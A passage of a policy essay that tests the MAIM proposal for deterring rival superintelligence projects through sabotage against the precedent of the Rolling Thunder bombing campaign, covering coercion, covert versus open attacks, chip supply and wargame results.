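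Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry harder to disrupt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, because even rumours of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. A rival could therefore see the fortification of a data centre as a sensible precaution or as a reason to attack before the work was finished.

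MAIM would also create something like the protected circles around Hanoi. Rivals are meant to spare data centres that only run consumer services, but the same chips can often serve customers or train new models. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so closely mixed that checking them would require intrusive access to a country's secrets. Without such access, a government could hide its most dangerous project among ordinary customers' work, much as North Vietnam put missile batteries where American pilots were not allowed to attack them.

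Sheltering a project this way could make the whole building a target. Defense.info, a website on military affairs, argues that running commercial work alongside military work becomes a liability once a site contributes meaningfully to military activity. Companies might therefore want to keep the two apart, which would help an attacker who wanted to spare civilians.

### What would make the attacks stop?

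A threat works only if giving in is better for the target than being attacked. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, doubt that this would be true under MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state would lose essentially the same thing by halting its AI development as it would from a successful attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply to especially risky methods such as recursion, so a state that complied could continue safer research. This is a real concession, but Washington also thought its demands were modest, and Hanoi cared most about what it was asked to give up. A government that saw recursion as its route to safety or victory would have the same objection.

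The target would also have to believe that the attacker would stop. If the United States slowed down after Chinese sabotage, it would need to know that China would leave other American projects alone and not use the time to overtake it. Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American ones. He also says that if China attacked the American programme while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. Promises of restraint from either side could easily look like tricks, as Johnson's peace offers did to Hanoi.

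Covert sabotage is a particularly poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend attacks that leave few signs, and note that because training runs are unpredictable, the attacks would be easier to hide. But if the victim's engineers blame a software fault, their government learns nothing about what the attacker wants. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked. This is true if the aim is to slow the project down, but a government has to know who attacked it before it can reach an agreement with them.

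Open sabotage would be clearer, but it would also make retaliation more likely. The victim might still misread the timing, because hackers may have to strike when they find a way in, just as the weather set the dates of the December 1966 raids near Hanoi. The victim could also mistake an ordinary power failure during a crisis for the next step in the escalation.

### Existential stakes and other powers

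Hanoi refused American terms mainly because it valued the South more than what the bombers could destroy. The stakes in a race to superintelligence could seem even higher. MIRI argues that if leaders believe the winner will dominate the world permanently, the prospect of delay will not deter them. The attacker would then have to threaten targets outside the AI programme, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

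High stakes would also make the attacker more determined. Le Duan could reasonably expect the Americans to tire of a war that mattered less to them than to him. A government that thought its own survival depended on stopping a rival's AI project would be less likely to lose interest. Its threats would be easier to believe than Johnson's, but the rival might be no more willing to give in.

Delaney puts rough numbers on this. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay the American programme by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

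0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's guesses, and the last may be the hardest to make, because whatever convinced China that superintelligence meant total dominance might also convince American leaders that it was too dangerous to stop.

The stakes may also be lower than either side thinks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to find useful and affordable ways to apply it. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough was technically impossible.

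The Soviet Union and China replaced much of what North Vietnam lost, but no larger patron could replace what the United States or China lost in attacks on its AI programme. Other countries might join the attacks instead. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. The United States could then satisfy China and still face attacks from Russia, so it would gain less by giving in to one attacker.

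### Where the comparison breaks down

North Vietnam could not bomb American cities, but the United States, China and Russia can all retaliate with nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to change this, because he doubts it would allow a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. Johnson withheld targets partly because he feared drawing in China and the Soviet Union. Under MAIM, the target itself would belong to a nuclear power, so the attacker would have even more reason to hesitate before attacking physically. The rival would probably know this and discount the threat of physical attacks.

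An AI project offers better targets than North Vietnam did, because its most important hardware sits in a few very large buildings. The attacker also may not need any concession if it only wants to cause a delay. But the length of the delay depends on whether the attacker destroys the installed chips or stops new ones from arriving.

As a made-up example, suppose a country has 100 units of chips and expects to double that number every year. An attack destroys 90 of them, but the country keeps installing new chips as planned.

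| Time after the attack | Planned chips | Chips after the attack | Time behind the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | About 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | About 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | About 2 months |

The attack would badly disrupt a project due to finish within the year but have little effect on one that was three years away. The table probably understates the delay, because new chips need buildings and electricity, which the attack might also have destroyed. If no new chips arrived, the country would be left with 10 units. The Americans had a similar problem with North Vietnam's oil, since they burned the storage tanks but ships kept bringing more oil.

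Stopping the supply of new chips would delay a long project much more than destroying one set of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. MIRI suggests basing deterrence on chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than research. But much of the chip production is in Taiwan, so attacking it could start a wider war.

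Delaying a rival's AI programme without winning a concession would still achieve more than Rolling Thunder, whose interdiction raids did not stop North Vietnam from sending more men south. But the attacker would eventually need to use the extra time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years while governments build a verification system. That system would need the rival's cooperation, which sabotage might make harder to get.

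### Would a large early strike be safer?

Rolling Thunder suggests that a government should not expect small attacks to persuade a determined rival, especially if the rival has time to adapt and doubts that the attacks would stop if it gave in. The case does not show that a government should begin with a large strike on a rival's data centres and chip supply, because nobody tried the air chiefs' plan in 1965, and it is doubtful that a faster campaign would have made Hanoi give up the South.

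A large early strike would give the rival less time to protect its project, but the attacker would also have less evidence that the project was dangerous. If the attacker waited for better evidence, the rival might already have the chips it needed. Both sides might be able to step back after a mistaken cyberattack, but this would be much harder after a missile attack on dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. If the rival rebuilt in secret, the attacker would have to strike again or threaten something worse, with fewer intelligence sources than before.

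These problems make the alternatives to sabotage look more attractive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Each side would still need some way to check the other, so the difficulty of observing AI research would remain, but a mistake would be less likely to lead directly to an attack.

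CNAS recommends that American officials hold an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. They would also need to take the results more seriously than senior officials took the Sigma games. MIRI's essay reports that in recent exercises on AI, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but its author had not yet seen any form of sabotage, including physical strikes, halt AI development. The sample is small, and as in the Sigma games, the outcome depends partly on how well the organisers assume the attacks would work.
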